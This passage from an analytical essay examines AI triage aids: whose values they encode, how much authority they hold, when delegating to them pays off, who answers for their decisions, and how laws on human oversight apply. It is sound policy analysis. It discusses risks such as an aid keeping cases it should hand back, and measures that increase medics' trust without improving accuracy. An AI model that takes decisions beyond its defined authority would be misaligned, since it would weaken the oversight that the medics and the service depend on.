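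All these experiments used simulated or written cases, and no participant had to explain an aid's poor choice to a family or a commanding officer. The experiments therefore measured trust and intentions, not how people would rely on an aid during an attack.

They also did not measure whether casualties would do better. Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will allow medics to treat more people more quickly. This could save lives if the aid is good, but a bad aid would lead medics to make mistakes faster.

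### Agreement with a poor aid

Matching an aid to a medic's values could increase her trust in it even if it is bad at medicine, because people may like being agreed with. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, a paper from outside the programme, gives some reason to worry about this. It reports a "belief alignment" effect in how people judge an AI's moral verdicts, and links it to their tendency to accept information that fits what they already believe.

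Clinicians can also use agreement as a sign of quality. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, one participant found no reason to distrust the model because "everything fits with my own clinical judgment from what I've seen". Participants also looked for evidence of validation and consistent performance.

It can be rational to treat an aid's agreement as evidence that it is accurate. Suppose a doctor chooses between two diagnoses and is right 80% of the time. A good aid is right 90% of the time and a poor one 60%, and their mistakes are independent of hers. She will agree with the good aid in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and with the poor one in 56% (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If an aid agrees with her ten times in a row, the odds that it is the good one rise about sixteenfold.

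This reasoning holds only when there is a correct diagnosis that both the doctor and the aid are trying to find. If they agree on how much a disability should count, that shows only that they share a value. The reasoning also fails if they make the same mistakes, as they might if the aid learned from doctors with the same training as this one.

The earlier example with casualties A and B shows how a shared mistake could mislead a medic. As before, treating B is worth 0.30. The medic sets w at 0.8 and puts A first because she believes he would gain 0.40 from treatment. He would actually gain only 0.35, so by her own values she should put B first. The table shows how four aids would decide.

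| Aid's w | Aid's estimate of A's gain | Worth of treating A first | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, the same as the medic's | 0.35 (correct) | 0.28 | B |
| 0.8, the same as the medic's | 0.40 (too high) | 0.32 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.35 (correct) | 0.245 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.40 (too high) | 0.28 | B |

Only one aid agrees with her. It shares both her values and her mistaken estimate, and it is the only one that gives the wrong answer by her own standards. If she trusts aids according to how often they agree with her, she will trust this one most. An alignment score based on matching her choices would also rank it highest.

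The programme seems to reply that alignment comes on top of competence. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence, aligned to expert decision makers". On this view, developers should first make sure that the aid is medically sound and then set its values. That order is sensible, and a service should not issue an aid with bad survival estimates.

This does not fully answer the objection, because every aid will have some weak areas and a medic in the field may have no way to check its estimates. If shared values make her less likely to question them, alignment could do harm even in an aid that is usually competent. A developer could meet the programme's target by making medics more willing to delegate without improving the aid, which makes this harm easy to overlook. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, whether a medic should delegate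 also depends on the aid's accuracy and the actions available to it.

None of the experiments described above varied the aids' accuracy separately from their alignment, as a good test would. Researchers could give participants a long series of cases decided by the four aids in the table, along with records of what happened to the casualties. The objection would be right if participants kept trusting the inaccurate aid that shares their values, but there would be less reason to worry if they stopped trusting it as its errors accumulated.

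### Agreeing with the reasons but not the decision

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) separated an adviser's recommendation from its reasons, although the two usually go together. In their experiment, 121 adults in the US and Britain completed a questionnaire about their values and then read advice on eight everyday dilemmas. In the paper's main example, a parent who cares most about family must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One AI adviser recommends more time with the children because being present matters. Another recommends the same thing because it leaves the parent free for a better offer later. A third recommends the promotion because the extra money will help support the children.

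Participants most often asked for advice from the third kind of adviser, which shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. This counts against the idea that people simply like having their decisions confirmed. They may want an adviser to show them another option without dismissing what they care about.

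However, Park and colleagues inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire. Someone who values family might still think the promotion is the better way to support it. So some participants who seemed to choose an adviser that disagreed with them may actually have agreed with it. Asking participants for their own decision first would have made the result clearer.

The preference for an adviser that disagreed also disappeared when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as responding to a conflict with someone close or screening job candidates. Participants could now refuse all three advisers, and they did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about whom to let draft a message, and 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf. The consulting and acting choices covered the same six tasks, unlike the drafting choices,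 so the increase from 12% to 38% is a fair measure of participants' reluctance to hand over control.

Among participants willing to delegate, none of the three kinds of adviser was clearly more popular than the others. This result doesn't fit In the Moment's hypothesis well, but it doesn't refute it. All three advisers shared either the participant's values or the decision those values favoured, so the study didn't test how people would treat an adviser that shared neither. Participants also had to choose without seeing how the advisers would handle the new tasks. And they could always do those tasks themselves, whereas a medic with forty casualties may have to delegate some decisions or leave people waiting.

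Participants with the strongest values were also more likely to refuse help. Park and colleagues divided them into three groups by how strongly they favoured one value over the other in the dilemmas. The group with the weakest preferences refused to consult any adviser 5% of the time, compared with 17% for the strongest. For drafting, refusals rose from 16% to 41%. Refusals to let an adviser act were common in all three groups and had no significant link with the strength of people's values. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but if medics behave similarly, those with the clearest values for an aid to match may be among the least willing to consult it.

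## Dividing authority and responsibility

A medic may be willing to delegate to an aid when she shouldn't, so a service has to decide how much authority the aid will have before anyone uses it in the field. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, summarises a ten-level scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. It runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision without human input. For contested decisions, five ways of dividing authority cover most of the practical choices. The choice among them depends on how urgent the decision is, whether it is reversible, and how far people disagree about the values involved.

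### From prediction to acting alone

An aid with the least authority only predicts. It gives the medic the survival chances of casualties A and B with and without treatment, and she decides whom to treat. This suits irreversible decisions where people's values differ, because the aid doesn't need a value for w, the weight given to a life with A's disability. But deciding this way takes time, and a medic with forty casualties would have to weigh dozens of pairs. The forecasts also involve some value judgements, since someone chose to predict survival rather than, for example, survival without constant pain.

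An aid that recommends an action would also tell her to treat B first. This helps when she has seconds instead of minutes, but the recommendation depends on a value of w. That is reasonable if the service has openly adopted that value or if her own is close to it. If hers is very different, she also needs the forecasts so that she can redo the calculation. Nothing happens until she acts, so she can still reject an irreversible step.

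An aid with more authority acts unless the operator vetoes it. For example, it might send the only helicopter to B after 20 seconds unless the medic stops it. Airliners' collision-avoidance systems work somewhat like this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that pilots defer to the system by default in split-second emergencies but can override it, for instance when the pilot of the other plane has obviously overridden theirs.

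Everyone on both planes wants to avoid a collision, so a pilot who doesn't override the collision-avoidance system probably agrees with its action. A medic who doesn't override a decision aid may be too busy treating a wound to respond. Letting the aid act unless she vetoes it therefore suits urgent actions that she can reverse soon afterwards, such as sending a helicopter but not amputating a limb, when the aid's choice is unlikely to conflict with her values.

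The service could also let the aid decide a defined class of cases and leave the rest to the medic. A sensible class would be cases in which the disputed value makes no difference. If the service allows any w from 0.8 to 1, the aid could decide the order of two casualties whenever every value in that range puts the same one first. A and B would qualify, because A comes first whenever w is above 0.75. If A's gain from treatment were 0.35 instead of 0.40, the threshold would be about 0.86, which is within the allowed range, so the medic would decide.

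This division works well when there are many casualties and little time, because the medic can concentrate on the cases that need her judgement. It is safer if she can correct mistakes in a second round of triage. Its main weakness is that the aid itself determines which cases belong to the class, so a bad forecast could lead it to keep a case it should have handed back. Developers could reduce this risk by having the aid test each pair with slightly higher and lower forecasts and keep only the pairs for which the answer stays the same.

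An aid has the most authority when it can't reach anyone and decides alone. For example, a drone carrying one pack of blood might lose its radio link above two casualties. The alternative to the aid's decision is then delay or chance, so even a mediocre aid may be worth having. The drone should wait if waiting would do little harm. But if a casualty is bleeding to death, waiting is irreversible too. Nobody can settle a disagreement about values at that point, so the service must have chosen w beforehand. The aid's authority should end as soon as someone answers.

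Triage is urgent, which favours giving the aid more authority, but its decisions are often irreversible and contested, which favours giving the aid less. A service can handle this conflict by dividing the decision into parts. For instance, the aid could decide which casualties to reassess first, recommend an order of evacuation, and give only forecasts when that order depends on w.

### Learning to defer

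Learning to defer is a method that uses past cases to work out which decisions software should make and which it should pass to an expert. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier to predict the answer and a rejector to choose between using that prediction and deferring to the expert. Each past case in the training data includes the true answer and the expert's answer.

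Let Y be the true answer, M the expert's answer and x the facts available to the software. To make the fewest errors, the software should defer when:

highest probability of any answer, given x ≤ probability that M = Y, given x

For example, software might estimate an 85% probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The software should defer to the radiologist if she is right in 90% of similar cases, but make the decision itself if she is right in only 80%.

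Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier together with the rule for deferring to the expert, so that the classifier can specialise in cases the expert finds difficult. In one illustration, the expert judges the larger of two groups of cases perfectly, while a simple classifier trained on both groups does badly on each. With joint training, the rule can leave the larger group to the expert, and the classifier can learn to judge the smaller one well.

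The method makes sense for pneumonia because the patient either has it or doesn't. For the choice between A and B, there is no true answer to put in the training data. Using the medic's choice as the true answer would not work, because she would always be counted as right and the software would always defer to her.

Using her colleagues' choices as the true answers would be worse. Suppose 60% of them would treat B first, while the medic sets w at 1 and always treats A first. If the true answer in each training case is the choice of a randomly selected colleague, she matches it 40% of the time, and software that always picks B matches it 60% of the time. The software would therefore take the decision away from her only because most of her colleagues have different values, and the developer would record this as an improvement in accuracy.

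Mozannar and Sontag also describe a more general version that gives each decision a penalty instead of marking it right or wrong. A service could set the penalties by counting lives, weighted by w. But it would have to choose w first, and also estimate what would have happened if the medic had treated the other casualty.

More recent methods relax other requirements but still need known correct answers. *Learning to defer* usually requires many decisions from each expert, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reduces that number by using a few past decisions to generate artificial ones. It tests this on ten simulated experts, each of whom is always right about certain categories. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) handles a changing set of experts but also scores them against known answers.

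Learning to defer could still help with the forecasts in triage. Services can record whether treated casualties survived, so the software could learn for which wounds the medic's estimates are better than its own. It could then use her estimates for those wounds and its own for the rest, while someone with proper authority sets w.

### When delegation is worthwhile

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of when a person should expect better results, judged by her own values, from delegating a decision to an AI system. Because her values are the standard, the theory doesn't require a known right answer. Her expected results depend on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning which problems it can deal with and what it can do about them.

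A medic who shares an aid's values should be willing to delegate every possible decision to it only if she has what the theory calls total trust in its beliefs. Total trust means that whenever she learns that the aid expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too. For example, if she learns that the aid expects at least five survivors, she must also expect at least five.

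The requirement is stricter if her values and the aid's may differ. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that she should delegate everything only if learning the aid's beliefs and values would lead her to agree with its preferences between any two actions, a condition close to perfect alignment.

In the running example, if the medic sets w at 1 and the aid sets it at 0.6, they will disagree whenever B's gain from treatment is between 60% and 100% of A's, even if they accept the same forecasts. This happens, for example, when B's gain is 0.30 and A's is 0.40. If the aid's w were 0.95, they would disagree about fewer pairs, but only an exact match would remove every disagreement.

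But she may not need to delegate everything. If two casualties would have the same degree of disability, w affects them equally, so it doesn't change their order. She could safely delegate those cases to an aid with a different w if its forecasts were good enough.

Herrmann and colleagues give an example in which someone faces a single bet on rain. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Her adviser will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she believes it will certainly rain if the forecast is 60% and certainly stay dry if it is 40%. She should let the adviser decide, whatever the price of the bet. The adviser would refuse some expensive bets that she would accept if she heard the forecast, but she still does better by delegating than by deciding without the forecast.

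Delegating cases to the aid can be worthwhile even if it will sometimes act against the medic's values. The theory favours delegation if, judged by her values, the total expected harm from the aid's mistakes is no greater than that from her own.

In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She always opens it, because the average is 2. Bob first looks in another box, which lets him rule out one of the values. But before deciding, he adds 4 to each payoff or subtracts 3 from it, at random. Alice loses an average of 1.67 through her own mistakes and would lose 1.75 through Bob's, so she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself.

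The same calculation applies to the medic with w = 1 and the aid with w = 0.6. The figures below are invented, except for the loss of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 expected lives each time the aid's values change a choice, as with A and B.

| Effect of delegating 100 cases | Number of cases | Lives per case | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid's values change the choice | 10 | −0.10 | −1.0 |
| The aid's better forecasts correct the choice | 20 | +0.08 | +1.6 |
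| The choice stays the same | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect | 100 | | +0.6 |

By the medic's values, delegation saves an average of 0.6 lives per 100 cases, even though the aid sometimes makes choices she would reject. The gain falls to zero if the aid's values change 16 choices, since 16 × 0.10 = 1.6. If they change 17 or more, she should keep the decisions.

But the medic may have better options. If she used the aid's forecasts with her own w, she could save the full 1.6 lives. Even if she had time to use them in only 8 of the 20 cases where they matter, she would save 0.64 lives, slightly more than by delegating. The service could also set the aid's w to 1, or have the aid hand back the ten cases in which w changes the answer. Delegating everything to an aid with the wrong w is a last resort, for when nobody can change the setting and the medic has almost no time.

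The net figure also does not show who benefits. In the ten cases where the aid's values change the choice, casualties like A lose a total of 4 expected lives (10 × 0.40), while casualties like B gain 3 (10 × 0.30). A medic who considers this discriminatory might reject the arrangement even though it saves more people overall. The theory can account for her objection if she can quantify it. If she thought each of these choices was as bad as losing 0.20 lives, she would break even at eight.

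A service can count how often the aid's values change its choices by running it twice on past cases, once with w = 1 and once with w = 0.6. The benefit of better forecasts is harder to estimate because estimating it requires good records of outcomes. If each corrected choice saved only 0.05 lives instead of 0.08, the gains and losses would cancel out.

Reach can matter even when two decision-makers have the same beliefs and values. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice has access to three boxes, while Bob has access to those and two others that never contain a loss. If each faces their own boxes equally often and refuses any box with a negative average value, Alice gains about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9. In triage, an aid connected to sensors on forty casualties could identify someone the medic hasn't reached yet. Greater reach can also make errors worse, because an aid that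 controls every ambulance in a city can do more harm than one that only suggests which of two patients to treat first.

The theory assumes that both parties have consistent values and beliefs and always choose what they expect to be best. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. They also suggest that someone could learn whom to delegate to through repeated trials, but note that this becomes less feasible as the stakes rise. A service can't justify letting an aid make hundreds of real triage decisions to find out whether it is bad. It should first use past cases and exercises to estimate the aid's benefits, then gradually give it more authority.

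### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the aid recommends B, the medic follows it, and A dies. A committee chose w = 0.6, a company produced the forecasts, and a commander decided that medics should use the aid. The medic is the easiest person to blame because she was there and made the final choice.

Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for what happened, even if she had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

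One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor without it, but also found deeper problems in how the plant was run. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a pipe involved in the accident but had kept the reactor running.

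Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that people judged their actions without giving enough weight to the plant's design and management. The risk of misplaced blame is greater with contested decisions, because an investigation may find no faulty equipment or false forecast. If the aid correctly followed a w that the public finds shocking, the medic could take the blame for a value she didn't choose.

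Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control of a system. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of human beings. A system can give the right answers in a test without meeting this condition. They describe software that distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, which worked well until it was shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, a triage aid might appear to follow medical need but actually respond to uniforms, if the most badly wounded people in its training data wore the same one. Testers could check for this by swapping the uniforms, as with the probes for affiliation.

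A system can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers, lawmakers or others instead of the operator's, so an aid with w = 0.6 could be under the service's control even when the medic disagrees with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise that people may dispute whose reasons are relevant, and say that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad values. A service therefore can't use the condition to decide what w should be, but the condition rules out an aid whose w nobody chose.

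The second condition, tracing, requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person may be responsible because of something they did earlier. A pilot who could have checked the collision-avoidance system before take-off but didn't may be responsible if it later prevents him from avoiding a crash. If he reasonably relied on engineers who did their checks badly, they may be responsible instead.

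Requiring an organisation to name one responsible person does not by itself prevent a moral crumple zone, because the organisation could train the medic, have her sign a form and then name her. It would be fairer to agree, before the aid goes into use, that whoever controls each part of the decision is responsible for that part.

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The aid badly misjudged A's chances | The developer and whoever approved the aid |
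| The value of w was indefensible | The committee that set it |
| The aid decided a case it should have handed back | Whoever defined and tested the class of cases |
| The medic had five seconds to veto a complex choice | Whoever designed the procedure |
| The medic entered the wrong wound despite having time to check | The medic |

More than one of these people may be responsible for the same death. If the developer knew that the forecasts were unreliable for chest wounds and the commander ignored a warning about this, both should answer for the death.

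### Whether human oversight protects people

Many governments have policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found two flaws. People generally can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can therefore legitimise flawed tools by letting an agency point to the human overseer instead of showing that the tool is fit for use. Frontline staff may then get the blame for failures they had no realistic way to prevent.

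One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing. Eric Loomis had objected that he couldn't examine how the company calculated it. The court relied partly on judges' discretion to disregard the score. Green argues that this kind of reasoning makes a questionable tool seem acceptable without fixing it or showing that judges can correct for its faults.

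In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector policy, and questions whether it is enough to preserve accountability.

People who oversee AI badly under some conditions might do better with more time, better information and real authority to disagree, but a service that relies on them should have to show that its own overseers can do the job. Allowing overrides isn't enough, since overseers may reject good advice as well as bad. Some agencies limit overrides for this reason, and the child-protection agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, requires a supervisor to approve some of them.

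Another reply is that overseers can do more than catch errors. In a contested decision, the medic may be there to apply values that the service has deliberately left to her. Green's evidence that people are bad at spotting wrong predictions doesn't show that they are bad at applying values. But it does mean a service shouldn't rely on the medic to also notice faulty forecasts while she is deciding under pressure.

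A person may also notice something outside the aid's data, such as a gunman or a casualty's medical bracelet. This is a good reason to let the operator stop the aid, even if they will rarely need to.

Green argues for institutional oversight rather than simply removing the human overseer. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and provide evidence that any planned human oversight will work. He would let the public review the justification and require the agency to get approval before using the algorithm. For triage, the justification would have to cover both the quality of the forecasts and the choice of w. This would take much longer than adding a veto button, but people with time to consider the hardest questions would be the ones answering them.

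### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output.

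*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases automation bias as "overtrust". The AI Act refers instead to reliance, which is a behaviour, so testers could look for it by observing what operators do when the system is wrong. But the Act calls for awareness of the tendency, and an operator can be aware of it and still lack the time to resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes a related criticism, that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause automation bias. If a hospital gives a nurse ten seconds per patient, for example, the nurse may not have time to act on even a carefully written warning from the developer.

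These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports, and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

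Either date could apply to an emergency triage aid, because the Act lists emergency patient triage among its stand-alone high-risk uses but also covers AI in medical devices. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to an army medic's aid but could apply to a similar one in a civilian hospital. Article 14 also doesn't specify whose values an aid should follow. A hospital could meet its requirements with w at 0.6 or at 1, although other laws might rule out the lower value.

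In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision aids as medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is exempt from device regulation if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

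In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support, the FDA interpreted these conditions as excluding software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, partly because people are more prone to automation bias when they have little time. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, but the condition about independent review still applies because it is in the statute. A doctor planning a cancer patient's treatment over several days could meet it much more easily than a medic with two bleeding casualties.

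The guidance determines which software the FDA regulates. It does not cover how a doctor and a software aid should share a decision, but it gives developers a reason to show the evidence behind a recommendation and leave the decision to the doctor.

California has a more direct rule for health insurers. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI system may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's own circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation.

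This rule divides authority by which mistake would be worse. It doesn't stop an insurer from using software to approve care automatically, since a wrong approval mostly costs money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. The same approach might work for some other contested decisions. For example, an aid could have authority to move a patient up the queue for intensive care but not to remove anyone from it. But when there is only one bed, moving one patient up moves another down, so the approach doesn't help with A and B.

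The California rule also has the weakness that Green identified. A physician who signs hundreds of software-prepared denials may formally satisfy the requirement without really considering the patients. Regulators would need to know what she saw and how long she spent on each case.

### Recording the decision

A fair review of a contested decision needs more than the choice and its outcome. If the record shows only that the aid recommended treating B, the medic treated A, and B died, she will look careless. The table shows what a fuller record might contain if she treated A because she counts both lives equally.

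| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts available at the time | Each casualty's wounds and vital signs, with the time of each reading |
| Forecasts and software version | A: 10% untreated, 50% treated; B: 60% untreated, 90% treated |
| Value setting, and who chose it | w = 0.6, set by the service's medical committee |
| How much the answer depends on the setting | A comes first if w is above 0.75 |
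| Who had authority | The aid recommends and the medic decides |
| What the medic saw, and for how long | "Treat B first", for 12 seconds |
| What she did, and why | Treated A; counts both lives equally |
| Outcome | A survived and B died |

Reviewers should first check whether she had authority to depart from the recommendation. If the service lets medics use any w from 0.6 to 1, she had that authority, and her choice follows from the forecasts because 0.40 is greater than 0.30. A reviewer who would have chosen B can argue for a different rule but shouldn't mark her decision as an error. If the service had the authority to fix w at 0.6 and had done so, reviewers would need to ask whether she had good grounds for disobeying and whether the service had good grounds for its rule.

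The record must include her reason, because the right response to her choice depends on it. If she had treated A because she mistakenly thought B was already dead, the same choice would call for better information or training, and if she had done it because A was her friend, it might call for discipline. The record should also keep her reason separate from the aid's explanation, so that the software's account doesn't replace hers.

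Reviewers should judge the decision before they learn the outcome. After A was treated, A still had a 50% chance of dying and B a 40% chance, so one death is weak evidence about whether the choice was reasonable. Reviewers should then examine the outcome together with those of many similar cases to find out whether the forecasts were wrong.

They should also compare her decision with others she has made. If she counts a disabled casualty's life in full only when he belongs to her own unit, the value she recorded is probably not the one she is following. They can't see this from a single record, and they may need several medics' records to see whether the service as a whole treats similar casualties differently.

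Medics can't fill in forms during an attack. The software could save the forecasts, settings and times automatically, and the medic could choose a reason from a short list or record a few words once the casualties are safe. The longer she waits, the more likely she is to reconstruct her reasons in light of what happened, so the record should show when she gave them.

The same record should include decisions made before the attack, such as who approved the aid, what tests they relied on and which warnings they received. The AI Act requires record-keeping and technical documentation for high-risk systems, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes. But a log of what the software did may not show why a committee chose w = 0.6. Without that explanation, A's family could find out what the medic did in those 12 seconds but not why the aid's instructions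 put him second.

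## What the aid should show, and when

A medic who sees only "Treat B first" cannot tell that the answer depends on w, the weight the aid gives to a life with casualty A's disability. A different display based on the same forecasts could make w obvious. The display therefore influences whose values decide the case, even after a service has settled who has authority to act.

### Five forms of output

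Suppose the aid uses w = 0.6. Its output for casualties A and B could take any of these forms (the medics' opinions are invented).

| Form | What the medic would see | What it reveals about w |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Treat B first. | Nothing |
| Ranked list | 1. B, score 0.30. 2. A, score 0.24. | Very little, because w is buried in A's score |
| Predicted consequences | Treat A first: A has a 50% chance of survival, B 60%. Treat B first: A has 10%, B 90%. A would have a severe disability, and B would recover fully. | She has to supply w herself |
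| Reasons for and against | For A: treatment helps him more. Against A: he would be severely disabled. For B: full recovery is likely. Against B: survival is likely even without treatment. | Disability counts against A, but she can't see how much |
| Spread of expert opinion | Of 20 medics, 12 would treat B first and 8 would treat A first. | Medics disagree, but she can't see why |

The ranked list hides w almost as well as the single recommendation does, though it looks more open. A's score is his gain of 0.40 multiplied by 0.6, and the medic could work out the 0.6 only if the list also gave the gain. The scores also look close, as if the choice hardly mattered, but a medic who counts both lives equally would put A well ahead, at 0.40 to 0.30.

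The medic still chooses w if the aid shows the predicted consequences without adding them up. If the aid summarised the options as 1.1 expected survivors for treating A first and 1.0 for treating B first, it would count all survivors equally, which sets w at 1. A summary in years of healthy life would push w below 1. Both summaries look like plain forecasts, so the medic may not notice the value judgement in them.

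Whoever writes a list of reasons decides what goes on it. Where the law requires equal weight for disabled patients, the list should not include A's disability. The spread of opinion would be more useful if the service had measured its medics' values and could report that 12 of the 20 set w below 0.75.

Any of these forms would expose w if it also gave the threshold of 0.75.

### Experiments on contested treatments

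Sepsis is a good test of different displays because clinicians disagree about when to give fluid and when to give vasopressors. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians each chose treatments for four patients. The advice came from a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, a program that uses past hospital records to estimate which doses best reduce deaths. Clinicians treated the first patient without advice and saw a recommendation in words for the second. For the third, they also saw which measurements had most influenced the program's assessment of the patient. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation with five treatments, ranked by expected result and coloured by how often clinicians had chosen them for similar patients.

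The form of the advice made little difference to their choices. They chose the aid's treatment about 42% of the time with all three forms, compared with 33% when they had not seen its advice. But the study had only 24 decisions for each form, and everyone saw the forms in the same order, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The clinicians' comments show that half of them tended to accept some parts of the advice and reject others, for example by giving fluid at once and holding back the vasopressor. They were divided about seeing other clinicians' choices. One dropped a plan to restart vasopressors after seeing how few others had done so, while another was "highly suspect of what other people do". Clinicians also rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw ranked alternatives than when they had no AI. This may be an improvement for a contested decision,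 since a case can seem easy only because the doctor has not considered the alternatives.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) compared the influence of other doctors' prescriptions and AI recommendations more directly in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor in 16 cases each. In each case, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's dose, or that dose with an explanation. Fluid doses differed from those prescribed without advice by an average of 70 ml an hour when doctors saw other doctors' doses, 90 when they saw the AI's, and 85 when they saw the AI's with an explanation. Only the two AI results were statistically significant.

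The colleagues' doses were real prescriptions, so they were probably closer to what the participants would have chosen anyway. The result therefore does not mean that doctors respect software more than their colleagues. The study also found no link between doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were and how closely they followed the explained advice, which gives developers a reason not to choose a form by asking users what they like. *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (2026) reports that expert reviewers of a cancer-treatment aid particularly valued ranked alternatives, but for the same reason this is only weak evidence for using them.

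In an earlier experiment, a ranked list did not protect clinicians from bad advice. For *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues showed 220 clinicians lists of five antidepressants, with estimates of how likely the patient was to stay on each drug and to stop taking it. Five specialists had already scored 24 drugs for each patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best.

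Clinicians' scores measure their agreement with five specialists. The average was 0.357 without advice and 0.384 when the list of five drugs began with one the specialists favoured, a difference that could be chance. The average fell to 0.299 when the researchers put a poor choice at the top, although the other four drugs were still reasonable. It was lowest, at 0.262, when an explanation linked the poor choice to the patient's medical history. Some low scores may reflect a defensible difference of opinion, but that can't explain the fall, because the same clinicians scored higher without the bad advice.

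In emergencies, the evidence slightly favours recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians, 22 of them still in training, had about two minutes per case to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Compared with no aid, a display that only organised the patient's information multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.26, which could be chance. A display that added risk predictions and a recommendation multiplied the odds by 1.80, a clear improvement, even though a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. But the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant, so the recommendation may not have been what helped.

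One surgeon in the study objected that "many of these decisions are based on values and not data". The researchers scored every decision against a known answer, so their results can't show which display works best for decisions based on values.

Language models can produce longer advice, with written plans and references. In Goh and colleagues' trial of patient management, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). References can make advice more persuasive even when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that physicians who had first answered wrongly adopted a model's correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, and 34% of the time otherwise. Among those who had first answered correctly, a citation cut the share who resisted incorrect advice from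 92% to 35%. A hurried medic may not notice that a citation can support a survival estimate but can't show that w should be 0.6.

A preference hidden in a chatbot's advice can also affect real care. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a month-long experiment at a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. Patients of randomly chosen doctors could consult a chatbot before their appointments. Its advice leaned away from medication and towards tests, and the care patients received shifted the same way. More testing may be good or bad for patients, but a chatbot should not settle that question by default.

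### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes an aid that makes no recommendation, which he calls evaluative AI. The operator suggests a hypothesis, and the aid gives the evidence for and against it. She can then try another and compare the two. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best in some settings, such as when an organisation makes decisions on a large scale.

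Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses the weight of evidence, a standard measure of how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

weight of evidence = log (chance of the fact if the hypothesis is true / chance of the fact if it is false)

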